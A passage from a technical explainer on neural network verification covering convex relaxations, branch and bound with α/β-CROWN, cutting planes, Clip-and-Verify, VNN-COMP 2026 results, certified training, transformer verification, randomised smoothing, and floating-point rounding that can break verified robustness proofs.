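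The barrier applies to methods that treat a ReLU as a function of the single number z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) instead treats it as a function of all the values that add up to z. In the example, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most x2 + ε, because x1 is at most ε and x2 + ε is never negative. Similarly, h2 is at most ε − x2. Adding these limits bounds the score of B by 2ε, which gives the exact radius, 1/2. The triangle gives a smaller radius because its upper line, (x1 + x2)/2 + ε, is the average of two valid limits, x1 + ε and x2 + ε, and using the average leads to a looser limit on the score of B. In experiments, a fast algorithm based on the tighter relaxation outperformed the best algorithm that the barrier allows.

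Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several ReLUs jointly. For the two ReLUs in the example, h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + ε holds in all four on/off patterns, whereas adding the two triangle upper bounds gives only h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2ε. The joint inequality also proves the exact radius.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example with only one unstable ReLU. The network computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to output up to (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2, so the upper bound on the network's output is 1.5. A relaxation that includes the stable value x2 adds the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which lowers the bound to the exact value of 1. The paper also cites a proof that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes this maximum.

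*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that a single layer can express any piecewise linear function of one input in a form that multi-neuron relaxations bound exactly.

Mao and colleagues also proved that a joint relaxation can give loose bounds if it handles one layer at a time, even if it captures every neuron in each layer perfectly. In one of their examples, the outputs (u1, u2) of the first ReLU layer can lie anywhere in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), or on either axis between 0 and 2. The remaining layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 at all these points. But the relaxation uses a convex region, and a convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the formula gives 0. The relaxation therefore cannot prove any lower bound above 0.

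The problem remains even when a relaxation covers several layers at once. If it covers only a fixed fraction of the layers, however large, Mao and colleagues can construct networks on which the error is arbitrarily large. They have formalised their proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their results mean that no convex relaxation of this kind can be a complete verifier by itself, however much computing time it gets. A complete verifier also has to divide the problem into cases.

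### Branch and bound

Branch and bound uses a cheap bound to avoid checking most of the on/off patterns individually. It keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole ball, and repeats three steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the case, because it contains no counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and replace the case with two new ones, in which that ReLU is on and off.

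If the list becomes empty, the property is true. If the verifier finds a real counterexample along the way, the property is false.

The example network needs two splits at radius 0.4:

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| whole ball | −0.2 | split on h1 |
| h1 off | 0.2 | discard |
| h1 on | −0.2 | split on h2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 0.2 | discard |
| h1 on, h2 on | 0.2 | discard |

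The first bound is 1 − 3ε = −0.2. With h1 off, the margin is 1 − h2, which is at least 0.2 because h2 is at most 0.8. With h1 on, h1 equals x1 + x2 exactly, but the upper line for h2 still allows a score of 1.2 for B at (0.4, 0.4), so the bound stays at −0.2. Fixing h2 as well makes the network linear, and the linear programs for the single patterns gave a smallest margin of 0.2 in both cases.

The search ends with three cases instead of four, because the case "h1 off" covers two patterns. The saving grows quickly with network size. If 300 ReLUs are unstable, a case that the verifier discards after ten splits covers 2^290 patterns.

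The choice of which ReLU to split affects how many splits the verifier needs. BaBSR, a widely used rule, estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the ReLU with the largest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes the bounds that result from splitting each one, and picks the ReLU with the best result.

The order of the cases matters too, at least when the property is false. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the first split produces cases with bounds of −2 and −1.8. The usual first-come, first-served order visits seven cases before it finds a counterexample. The paper's verifier, Oliva, splits the case with the bound of −2 first, because a counterexample seems more likely there, and finishes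 after five. Across 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times faster on MNIST networks and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10 networks than the existing methods tested. The largest gains were on false properties. If the property is true, the verifier has to discard every case anyway, so the order hardly matters.

A verifier can also split the ball. Halving the square at x1 = 0 in the example raises the bound to about 0.47 in the left half, but only to −0.07 in the right. Halving the right half again gives bounds of 0.28 and 0.04, so this method also ends with three cases. Splitting the ball suits networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five. For images, halving one pixel's range changes little. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) splits on ReLUs because that works better when there are many inputs.

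### Tuning slopes and multipliers

In the example at (0, 0), only the upper lines matter. The lower lines come into play when a ReLU supports the expected class. Take the ball of radius 0.45 around (1, 0.8), where B scores 2 and should keep winning. Here x1 lies between 0.55 and 1.45 and x2 between 0.35 and 1.25, so h1 is always on and h2 is unstable. Replacing h2 with its lower line α(x1 − x2) gives:

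margin of B = x1 + x2 + h2 − 1
≥ (1 + α)x1 + (1 − α)x2 − 1
≥ −0.1 + 0.2α

The bound is −0.1 with α = 0, which proves nothing, and 0.1 with α = 1, which is the true minimum. The usual rule would give α = 1 here, but sometimes neither 0 nor 1 gives a good bound. For ReLU(x) − x/2 with x between −1 and 1, both slopes give a lower bound of −1/2, while α = 1/2 gives the exact minimum, 0. α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop optimizing at any time without risking a false proof.

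β-CROWN adds a second set of adjustable numbers, which bring in the conditions that splitting creates. Suppose the verifier keeps α = 0 in the same ball and splits on h2. In the "off" case, the margin is x1 + x2 − 1. Its minimum over the whole ball is −0.1, at (0.55, 0.35), but h2 is on at that point, so the point does not belong to the case. CROWN ignores the condition x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and returns −0.1. No unstable ReLUs remain, so the verifier has nothing left to split and is stuck.

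β-CROWN adds β(x1 − x2) to the margin, where β is at least 0. The extra term is never positive at a point in the case, so a lower bound on the new formula is also a lower bound on the margin there. For β from 0 to 1, the minimum over the ball is −0.1 + 0.2β. At β = 1 it reaches 0.1 and settles the case.

The multipliers can also be used to show that a case is empty. In the ball of radius 0.2 around (0.3, 0), both ReLUs are unstable, but they cannot both be off, because that would require x1 ≤ 0 and x1 is at least 0.1. If both conditions have the same multiplier β, the lower bound is 1 + 0.2β, which grows without limit as β increases. A lower bound can grow without limit only if the case contains no inputs.

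Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete. With the best possible α and β, β-CROWN gives the same bound as the linear program that includes the split conditions, provided both use the same l and u for each ReLU. β-CROWN can also tune l and u, which can make its bound tighter than that linear program's.

The main benefit in practice is speed. On 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network, a verifier that used BaBSR with linear programs averaged about 1,000 branches and 2,368 seconds per property, and 36% of the properties reached the one-hour limit. β-CROWN with FSB averaged 208,000 branches in 118 seconds, and 3% reached the limit. (Wang and colleagues took the older verifier's figures from earlier publications, so differences in hardware account for some of the gap.)

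They also compared branching with the multi-neuron relaxations kPoly and PRIMA. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that each method proved robust, and the last column gives an upper limit on that percentage, obtained from attacks.

| Network | CROWN/DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | β-CROWN with branching | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 5 × 100 | 16.0 | 44.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
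| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8 | 34.7 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |

Joint relaxations more than tripled the share of images proved robust on the two MNIST networks, but splitting into many cases with bounds that are faster to compute did even better. On the small convolutional network, β-CROWN averaged 7 seconds per image, compared with 42 for PRIMA and 477 for kPoly. The two approaches can be combined. Mao and colleagues proved that with the strongest layer-by-layer joint relaxation, the worst-case number of final cases is never higher than with a single-neuron relaxation, and on one network they constructed, it is exponentially lower than with DeepPoly. That relaxation takes too much computation for large networks, and they leave practical algorithms to future work.

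### Cutting planes and learned conflicts

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that excludes part of the relaxation without excluding any input that could be a counterexample. The joint inequality h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + ε is an example. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation, each with its own multiplier. It can take these cutting planes from an integer-programming solver, which generates them routinely.

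BICCOS derives its cutting planes from cases it has already proved. Suppose it has shown that the example network at radius 0.4 has no counterexample with both ReLUs on. Let a1 and a2 again each be 1 if its ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. Any counterexample must then satisfy a1 + a2 ≤ 1. Since h1 ≤ 0.8a1 and h2 ≤ 0.8a2, B scores at most 0.8 in every remaining case, and this finishes the proof without another split. In a large network, BICCOS can apply the same inequality in distant parts of the search.

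Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, ran the three methods on the same networks. On an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, β-CROWN proved 71.0% of the images robust at an L∞ radius of 0.3, GCP-CROWN 71.5% and BICCOS 76.0%. Attacks showed that at most 76.5% could be proved robust. On one CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, the methods proved 42.0%, 47.5% and 48.0% respectively, and the upper limit from attacks was 53.0%.

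NeuralSAT uses proved cases in a similar way, but records them as logical clauses. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe it as a combination of conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in logic solvers, with a second solver that uses bounds to check whether a case can contain a counterexample. In the example at radius 0.4, NeuralSAT could proceed as follows:

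1. Assume that h1 is on and then that h2 is on.
2. Use bounds to show that B cannot reach a score of 1, which is a conflict.
3. Record the clause "h1 is off or h2 is off".
4. Whenever h1 is on in a later case, conclude at once that h2 is off.

Reluplex already traced a contradiction back to the split that caused it. A learned clause also rules out combinations that the solver has not reached yet.

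### Clip-and-Verify

CROWN's last formula can prove part of the ball even when its minimum is negative. In the example at radius 0.4, the formula is 0.2 − x1. Its minimum is −0.2, but it is positive wherever x1 is below 0.2, so that part of the ball is already proved. Most verifiers keep only the minimum and then split the entire ball. Clip-and-Verify, which Zhou and colleagues built into the α,β-CROWN verifier, removes the proved part before splitting.

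Its less compute-intensive version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the ball to the smallest box that contains every input whose classification is still unproved. In the example, x1 now lies between 0.2 and 0.4, while x2 keeps its full range. The inputs of both ReLUs then lie between −0.2 and 0.8, so their upper lines become 0.8(z + 0.2). Backward substitution bounds B's score by 0.8(2x1 + 0.4), which is at most 0.96, so the margin is at least 0.04. Clipping therefore proves robustness at radius 0.4 without any splits, while branch and bound needed two.

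Relaxed clipping works less well when the boundary runs diagonally. In the case where h1 is off, the condition x1 + x2 ≤ 0 removes half of the square, but the smallest box around the other half is still the whole square. Complete clipping therefore uses the condition directly when it recomputes a neuron's bounds. If a neuron in a later layer receives 2x1 + x2, its upper bound over the square is 1.2. Under the condition, this sum is at most x1, so the bound falls to 0.4.

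With one condition, complete clipping reduces each bound to a problem with a single unknown multiplier and solves it exactly by sorting a list. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with Gurobi limited to ten steps per problem. The bounds were about equally accurate, but Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, while complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds.

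To measure what each part contributes, researchers counted the cases the verifier examined on three sets of competition problems in which it splits the input region.

| Version | Aircraft collision avoidance | Stability of neural controllers | Networks in computer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | 7,154,387 | 142,293,985 | 4,440,252 |
| relaxed clipping | 3,124,100 | 92,402,227 | 2,691,750 |
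| relaxed clipping, done after each split instead of before | 2,557,715 | 66,412,652 | 2,300,894 |
| relaxed and complete clipping | 1,533,068 | 5,334,421 | 2,141,288 |

The full method cut the number of cases by 79%, 96% and 52%. This did not always save time, because complete clipping does more work on each case. Compared with relaxed clipping, it reduced the total time on the controllers from 99 seconds to 84, but increased it on the computer-systems problems from 1,194 seconds to 2,846. With clipping, the verifier could prove only one more property on the aircraft networks and no additional ones on the other two sets.

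The additional proofs came on larger image classifiers, where the verifier splits on ReLUs. Adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of proved properties from 121 to 131 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark, where at most 168 can be true, and from 138 to 144 on Tiny ImageNet, where at most 157 can be true. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN still combines CROWN, tuned slopes, split multipliers and both kinds of cutting plane. They report that it also uses integer programming with bounds from α-CROWN for smaller networks.

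## How much today's solvers can prove

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020, provides the fullest public record of what verifiers can do. The organisers run all entrants on the same problems and on rented computers of equal cost, with settings that each team supplies. Ladner and colleagues list 13 verifiers in the 2026 edition, and Kaulen and colleagues describe seven in the 2025 edition.

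### The 2026 competition

An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 groups, or benchmarks, and a second track had 245 instances in six more. Time limits in the main track averaged about 140 seconds, ranging from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier.

Verifiers get no extra points for answering before the time limit. The organisers add up each verifier's points on a benchmark and rescale them so that the best verifier gets 100. The main track has 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score is 2,400. Rescaling gives a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080. It also means that a verifier can score 100 without solving every instance, as α,β-CROWN did on one benchmark of image classifiers, where it settled 38 of 60.

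Seven benchmarks, with about 900 instances in total, test plain local robustness, which means that every image within a given distance of a reference image gets the right class. They cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet, traffic signs and handwritten digits, among others. Some other benchmarks test the same property over a region that is not a norm ball. In safeNLP, for example, the region is the smallest box around the vectors that represent several rewordings of a sentence. In MetaRoom, it is the range of values that each pixel takes as a camera moves very slightly. Most of the remaining benchmarks concern controllers, power grids, databases and aircraft collision avoidance.

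| Verifier | Score | Counterexamples found | Properties proved | Settled, out of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 (94%) |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 (92%) |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 (78%) |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 (46%) |

α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, has won every edition since 2021. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal program that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and answers "unknown" if all three fail. It never splits a problem into cases. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods earn most of their advantage on properties that are true.

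Verifiers have improved greatly on the networks that researchers have studied longest. The competition includes 186 instances on the aircraft networks from the first Reluplex experiments. Some of these originally took days, and others never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The totals are weaker evidence about image classifiers, because nearly a third of the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants) and 30 inputs. The next table gives the number of properties proved and counterexamples found on three of the robustness benchmarks.

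| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA (small fully connected networks) | 180 | 25 + 127 | 25 + 127 | 21 + 126 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 + 33 | 125 + 33 | 0 + 33 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 0 + 11 |

These shares are not certified accuracies, because the benchmarks' designers did not pick the images at random. For CIFAR-100 they removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, which is why SuperSimple proved nothing there. For Challenging Certified Training, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties and then chose instances of varying difficulty, including 18 that it had not settled within 1,000 seconds.

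The entrants also help to shape the test. They vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24. Most teams adjust their settings to each benchmark, so someone who runs the same program on a new network may get worse results. (NeuralSAT's developers say that theirs needs no such tuning.)

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner's score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write its code over two months, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software whose makers tell an AI model what they want instead of writing the code themselves.

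The verifier mostly uses familiar techniques: bound propagation, zonotopes, integer programming and slopes tuned as in α-CROWN. Its developers call its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors "maybe new". The verifier came second in both tracks, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

The same university's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh and settled 1,378 instances, but the comparison is a little unfair because nnenum runs without a graphics processor and entered only about half the benchmarks. Still, Vibecheck's result suggests that two experts with a coding agent can now rebuild most of what the leading teams developed over several years. Vibecheck's largest shortfall in the table above is on Challenging Certified Training, where it proved 22 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 27.

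### Why parameter count misleads

The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters, in a benchmark that encodes logical formulas as networks, to 138 million, in the image classifier VGGNet16. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The image-generating networks in the cGAN benchmark have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs can vary, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 instances. The CIFAR-100 networks have at most 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 varying inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 160 of the 200 instances.

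The number of input values that can change limits how complicated the network's behaviour can be within the region. The VGGNet16 benchmark uses one network, but its properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. If only one value can change, the possible inputs form a line segment. A ReLU network's output along that segment is a chain of straight pieces, which a verifier can follow one after another.

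In the example network, suppose x2 stays at 0 and x1 varies between −ε and ε. Both ReLUs then receive x1, so they switch on together. This leaves two on/off patterns instead of four, and B's score is either 0 or 2x1.

Unstable ReLUs also make verification harder, since each one may force the verifier to consider two cases. Li and Nguyen's ReluSplitter benchmark isolates this effect. Their program takes a network and a property and produces another network that computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs, which makes the property harder to verify.

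The example network shows how this is possible. In the ball of radius 0.4 around (1, 0), z1 lies between 0.2 and 1.8, so the first ReLU is always on. But ReLU(z1) can also be written as:

ReLU(1 + ReLU(z1 − 1) − ReLU(1 − z1))

The two inner ReLUs differ by exactly z1 − 1, so the formula leaves the network's output unchanged for every z1. But both ReLUs switch at z1 = 1, which is inside the range, so the network now has two more unstable ReLUs.

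### Training on bounds

Since equivalent networks can differ so much in how hard they are to verify, it makes sense to train ones that are easy to verify. Certified training does this by computing bounds during training and optimizing the network to improve them.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures the network's error on the training examples. With two classes and a margin m, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which shrinks as the margin grows. Training methods differ in which margin they use for m. The table shows the results for the example network at (0, 0), with A as the correct class and a radius of 0.2.

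| Training | Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | the margin at the input itself | 1 | 0.31 |
| adversarial | the smallest margin that an attack finds in the ball | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| certified, with intervals | a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball | 0.2 | 0.60 |

An attack can miss the worst input, so the adversarial loss may underestimate the true worst-case loss. Interval arithmetic never overestimates the smallest margin, so the certified loss is never below the true worst-case loss. Reducing the certified loss therefore pushes down the true loss too, and it pushes the network towards weights that give tight interval bounds, which makes the later proof easier.

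Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the oldest of the current methods. Its intervals are very loose at first, so training begins with mostly the ordinary loss and a small radius, then gradually shifts to the certified loss at the full radius. MTL-IBP, a later method, mixes the certified and adversarial losses:

loss = α × certified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

With α = 0.5, the example above has a loss of 0.52. A larger α usually gives more provable robustness and less ordinary accuracy. (This α has nothing to do with the slopes in α-CROWN.)

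Another recent training method, SABR, runs an attack and then computes intervals only for a small box around the point the attack found. These intervals do not cover the whole ball, so they do not prove robustness, but training does not require a proof. After training, a complete verifier checks the whole ball.

The best current methods use intervals, even though these are the loosest bounds. This can work because a bound's looseness depends on the network, as Salman and colleagues' measurements showed for linear bounds, and training can change the network so that the bound is tighter.

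Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on each network for all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results as percentages.

| Dataset and L∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
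| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

At a radius of 8/255, still too small a change to alter what a photograph shows, the verifier proves robustness for barely a third of the images. The network misclassifies 43% of the images even when they are unaltered, and these account for most of the images not proved robust.

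The timeouts leave some comparisons open. The first network's true share of robust images lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, where the upper figure assumes that every undecided image is robust. For the wide version, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%, so the wide network may be more robust than the first and only harder to verify. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, using more than 830 hours of computation without producing an answer.

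### Comparing training methods fairly

A training method has many settings, and changing them trades ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy. Researchers have usually published results for one combination of settings per method. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that this makes comparisons misleading, because which method comes out ahead can depend on the settings each team chose.

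They compared whole Pareto fronts instead. A combination of settings is on a method's Pareto front if no other combination improves one of the two accuracies without lowering the other. To find the fronts, they ran an automated search with 300 trials for each method and dataset. The search used fast incomplete verifiers to estimate certified accuracy, and they then checked a selection of the best networks with α,β-CROWN.

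Careful tuning improved both older and newer methods. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds to IBP, gained nearly 6% in ordinary accuracy over the best published results, but SABR and MTL-IBP still did best. SABR led at high ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP was slightly ahead on certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined Pareto front, and plain IBP was among the best when ordinary accuracy mattered more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

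Kaulen and colleagues also tested the effect of choosing settings by results on the test images, which is common in this field. When they chose settings on separate validation images instead, the resulting fronts were strictly worse in every case. Published results therefore overestimate how well these methods do on new images. In their main experiments, they still chose settings on the test images to keep the results comparable with earlier work.

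They found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged, so such studies could be run much faster. For MTL-IBP at radius 2/255, the shorter limit reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

A further problem is that provable robustness can vary widely with the random seed used in training. Le and Cao found this at radii of 0.006, 0.007 and 0.008 in ten MNIST networks trained from different seeds. At 0.006, the verifier proved 81.6% of the images robust on average, with a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points between networks. At 0.008, it proved 22.3%, with a standard deviation of 20.5 points.

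One response would be to train several networks and keep the best. To test this, Le and Cao split their 100 images in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. On MNIST the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. On the images of Martian frost it fell as low as 0.311, so a network that looks unusually robust on one set of those images may be ordinary on another.

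Le and Cao argue that many published improvements are unconvincing because they are smaller than the spread between seeds. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they trained their networks in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples or bounds, while the papers they criticise propose methods for making robustness provable. Those methods may produce less variation between seeds. Repeating the experiment with certified training would settle the question. Until someone does, a gain of two or three points from a single seed deserves some suspicion.

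### Transformers and other large models

Most of the networks so far are small by current standards, and nearly all use ReLUs. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are harder to verify. A transformer computes weights for how strongly each part of the input should influence every other part, then multiplies them by other values also computed from the input. These products mean the network is no longer piecewise linear, so fixing every ReLU as on or off no longer leaves a linear program. A verifier therefore also needs bounds on products and on softmax.

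Researchers have to scale vision transformers down considerably to verify them. For the competition, the α,β-CROWN team built two, with two and three layers and about 70,000 parameters each. They replaced the standard layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation once training ends. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties use a radius of only 1/255.

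*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds with adjustable parameters for transformers, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. The method verified many instances that earlier methods could not, and its advantage grew with the depth of the network.

Memory is another limit. Standard implementations of bound propagation keep the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts two techniques for training large models to split this data across several GPUs.

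A verifier can also divide the proof. Duong et al., in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, cut a network into consecutive parts. They prove that the outputs of one part stay within certain limits, then assume only those limits when verifying the next. The proof for the example network at radius 0.2 works this way. It first shows that h1 and h2 are each at most 0.4, then that any two such values give B a score of at most 0.8. If the limits are too loose to finish the proof, the method refines them. On 140 properties of seven networks, it verified nearly seven times as many properties as the best existing verifiers.

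Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes to check BERT-tiny, a classifier with 4.4 million parameters, on texts of eight tokens (words or pieces of words). Text has no pixels, so the perturbation applies to the vectors that represent the tokens. Most vectors in the norm ball don't correspond to any actual word.

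The same work extends the method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The property to be proved is that the model's top choice for the next token stays the same. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, and tracking how all their scores depend on the input would take too much computation, so the method builds its zonotope on a smaller set of scores. The experiments used 50 text samples at each radius.

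*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes for language models, through the verifier CORA. In September 2026, three of NeuralSAT's developers, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, published ZonoGPT, which is designed for larger GPT models.

Much larger networks can be verified if their designers plan for the proof from the start. Hu and colleagues built ImageNet classifiers with one to two billion parameters. These networks use only operations that never increase the L2 distance between two inputs, such as multiplying by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. The whole network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however many layers it has. If the margin at an image is m, no change of L2 size below m/√2 can alter the class.

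These networks improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1 by up to eight percentage points over earlier networks of this kind. The method does not help with a network already trained in the usual way.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also reaches large models, and it works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs. It replaces the classifier f with a new classifier g, which returns the class that f is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value of the input x.

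Suppose that f chooses class A with probability p when the noise is centred on x, and that p is above 1/2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g then returns A at every point whose L2 distance from x is less than:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. Moving x by a small distance r shifts the cloud of noisy inputs only slightly, so most of the old cloud overlaps the new one. In the worst case, the boundary of class A is a flat surface at right angles to the move, and the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This probability stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than R.

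For the example network at (0, 0) with σ = 0.5, the probability of A is about 0.788. Φ⁻¹(0.788) is about 0.80, so g returns A at every L2 distance below 0.40. This result applies only to g, so it doesn't show that the original network keeps class A up to 0.5.

For a large network nobody can calculate p exactly, so the method estimates it from samples. It runs f on many noisy copies of x and computes a lower limit on p that is correct with high probability, typically 99.9%. If f classifies all of 1,000 copies as A, the limit is 0.993 and the radius is about 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, all classified as A, the radius rises only to about 3.81σ. Adding more noise also raises the radius, but it makes the images harder to classify, so accuracy falls.

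In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove noise from the noisy images, then gave them to an ordinary classifier. They reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, without training either model for the purpose.

Such a figure is not directly comparable with those of α,β-CROWN, because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically up to 0.1%, and applies to the smoothed classifier g, which needs many runs of the network for every prediction. The guarantee is also weak for the L∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, the corners of an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 are at an L2 distance of about 1.74 from its center, so a smoothing certificate would need an L2 radius that large to cover the ball.

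## Whether a solver's answer can be trusted

An "unsat" answer, unlike a "sat" answer, comes without a counterexample that anyone can check. It may be wrong because the verifier has a bug. Even if it is right about the network as a mathematical formula, it may not hold for the program that runs, because computers round numbers.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers reason about a network as if it computed with real numbers. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) that the main machine-learning libraries typically use a 32-bit format, while some chips tend to use 16 or 8 bits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits.

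Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. In the 32-bit floating-point format, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2^−23, or about 1.00000012. Suppose class A scores exactly 1 and class B's score is the sum of 1, 2^−24 and 2^−24.

- From left to right, 1 + 2^−24 falls halfway between two neighbouring numbers and rounds to 1. The second addition does the same, so B scores 1 and ties with A. Software that returns the first of the tied classes answers A.
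- If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 2^−23. B then scores 1 + 2^−23 and wins.

Programmers rarely choose this order. It depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once, and on some systems it varies from run to run.

The example network has the same problem close to its exact radius of 0.5. At radius 0.5 − 2^−25, the smallest margin around (0, 0) is 2^−24, so the robustness property is true over the real numbers. But a 32-bit program given the input (0.5 − 2^−25, 0.25) computes:

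- h1 = 0.75 − 2^−25, which rounds to 0.75
- h2 = 0.25 − 2^−25, which the format can store exactly
- score of B = 1 − 2^−25, which rounds to 1

B ties with A, so the property is false for this program. In 64-bit arithmetic, each step is exact and A scores higher. A 32-bit program that simplified the score of B to 2x1 would also output A.

### Proofs that fail when the network runs

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding can invalidate a complete verifier's results. Jia and Rinard trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and picked 32 images from each dataset that MIPVerify had proved robust. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then searched the norm ball around it for an image that the network misclassified when run. They repeated the search with five implementations of the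 convolutional layers available in PyTorch.

| How the network runs | MNIST proofs broken, of 32 | CIFAR-10 proofs broken, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
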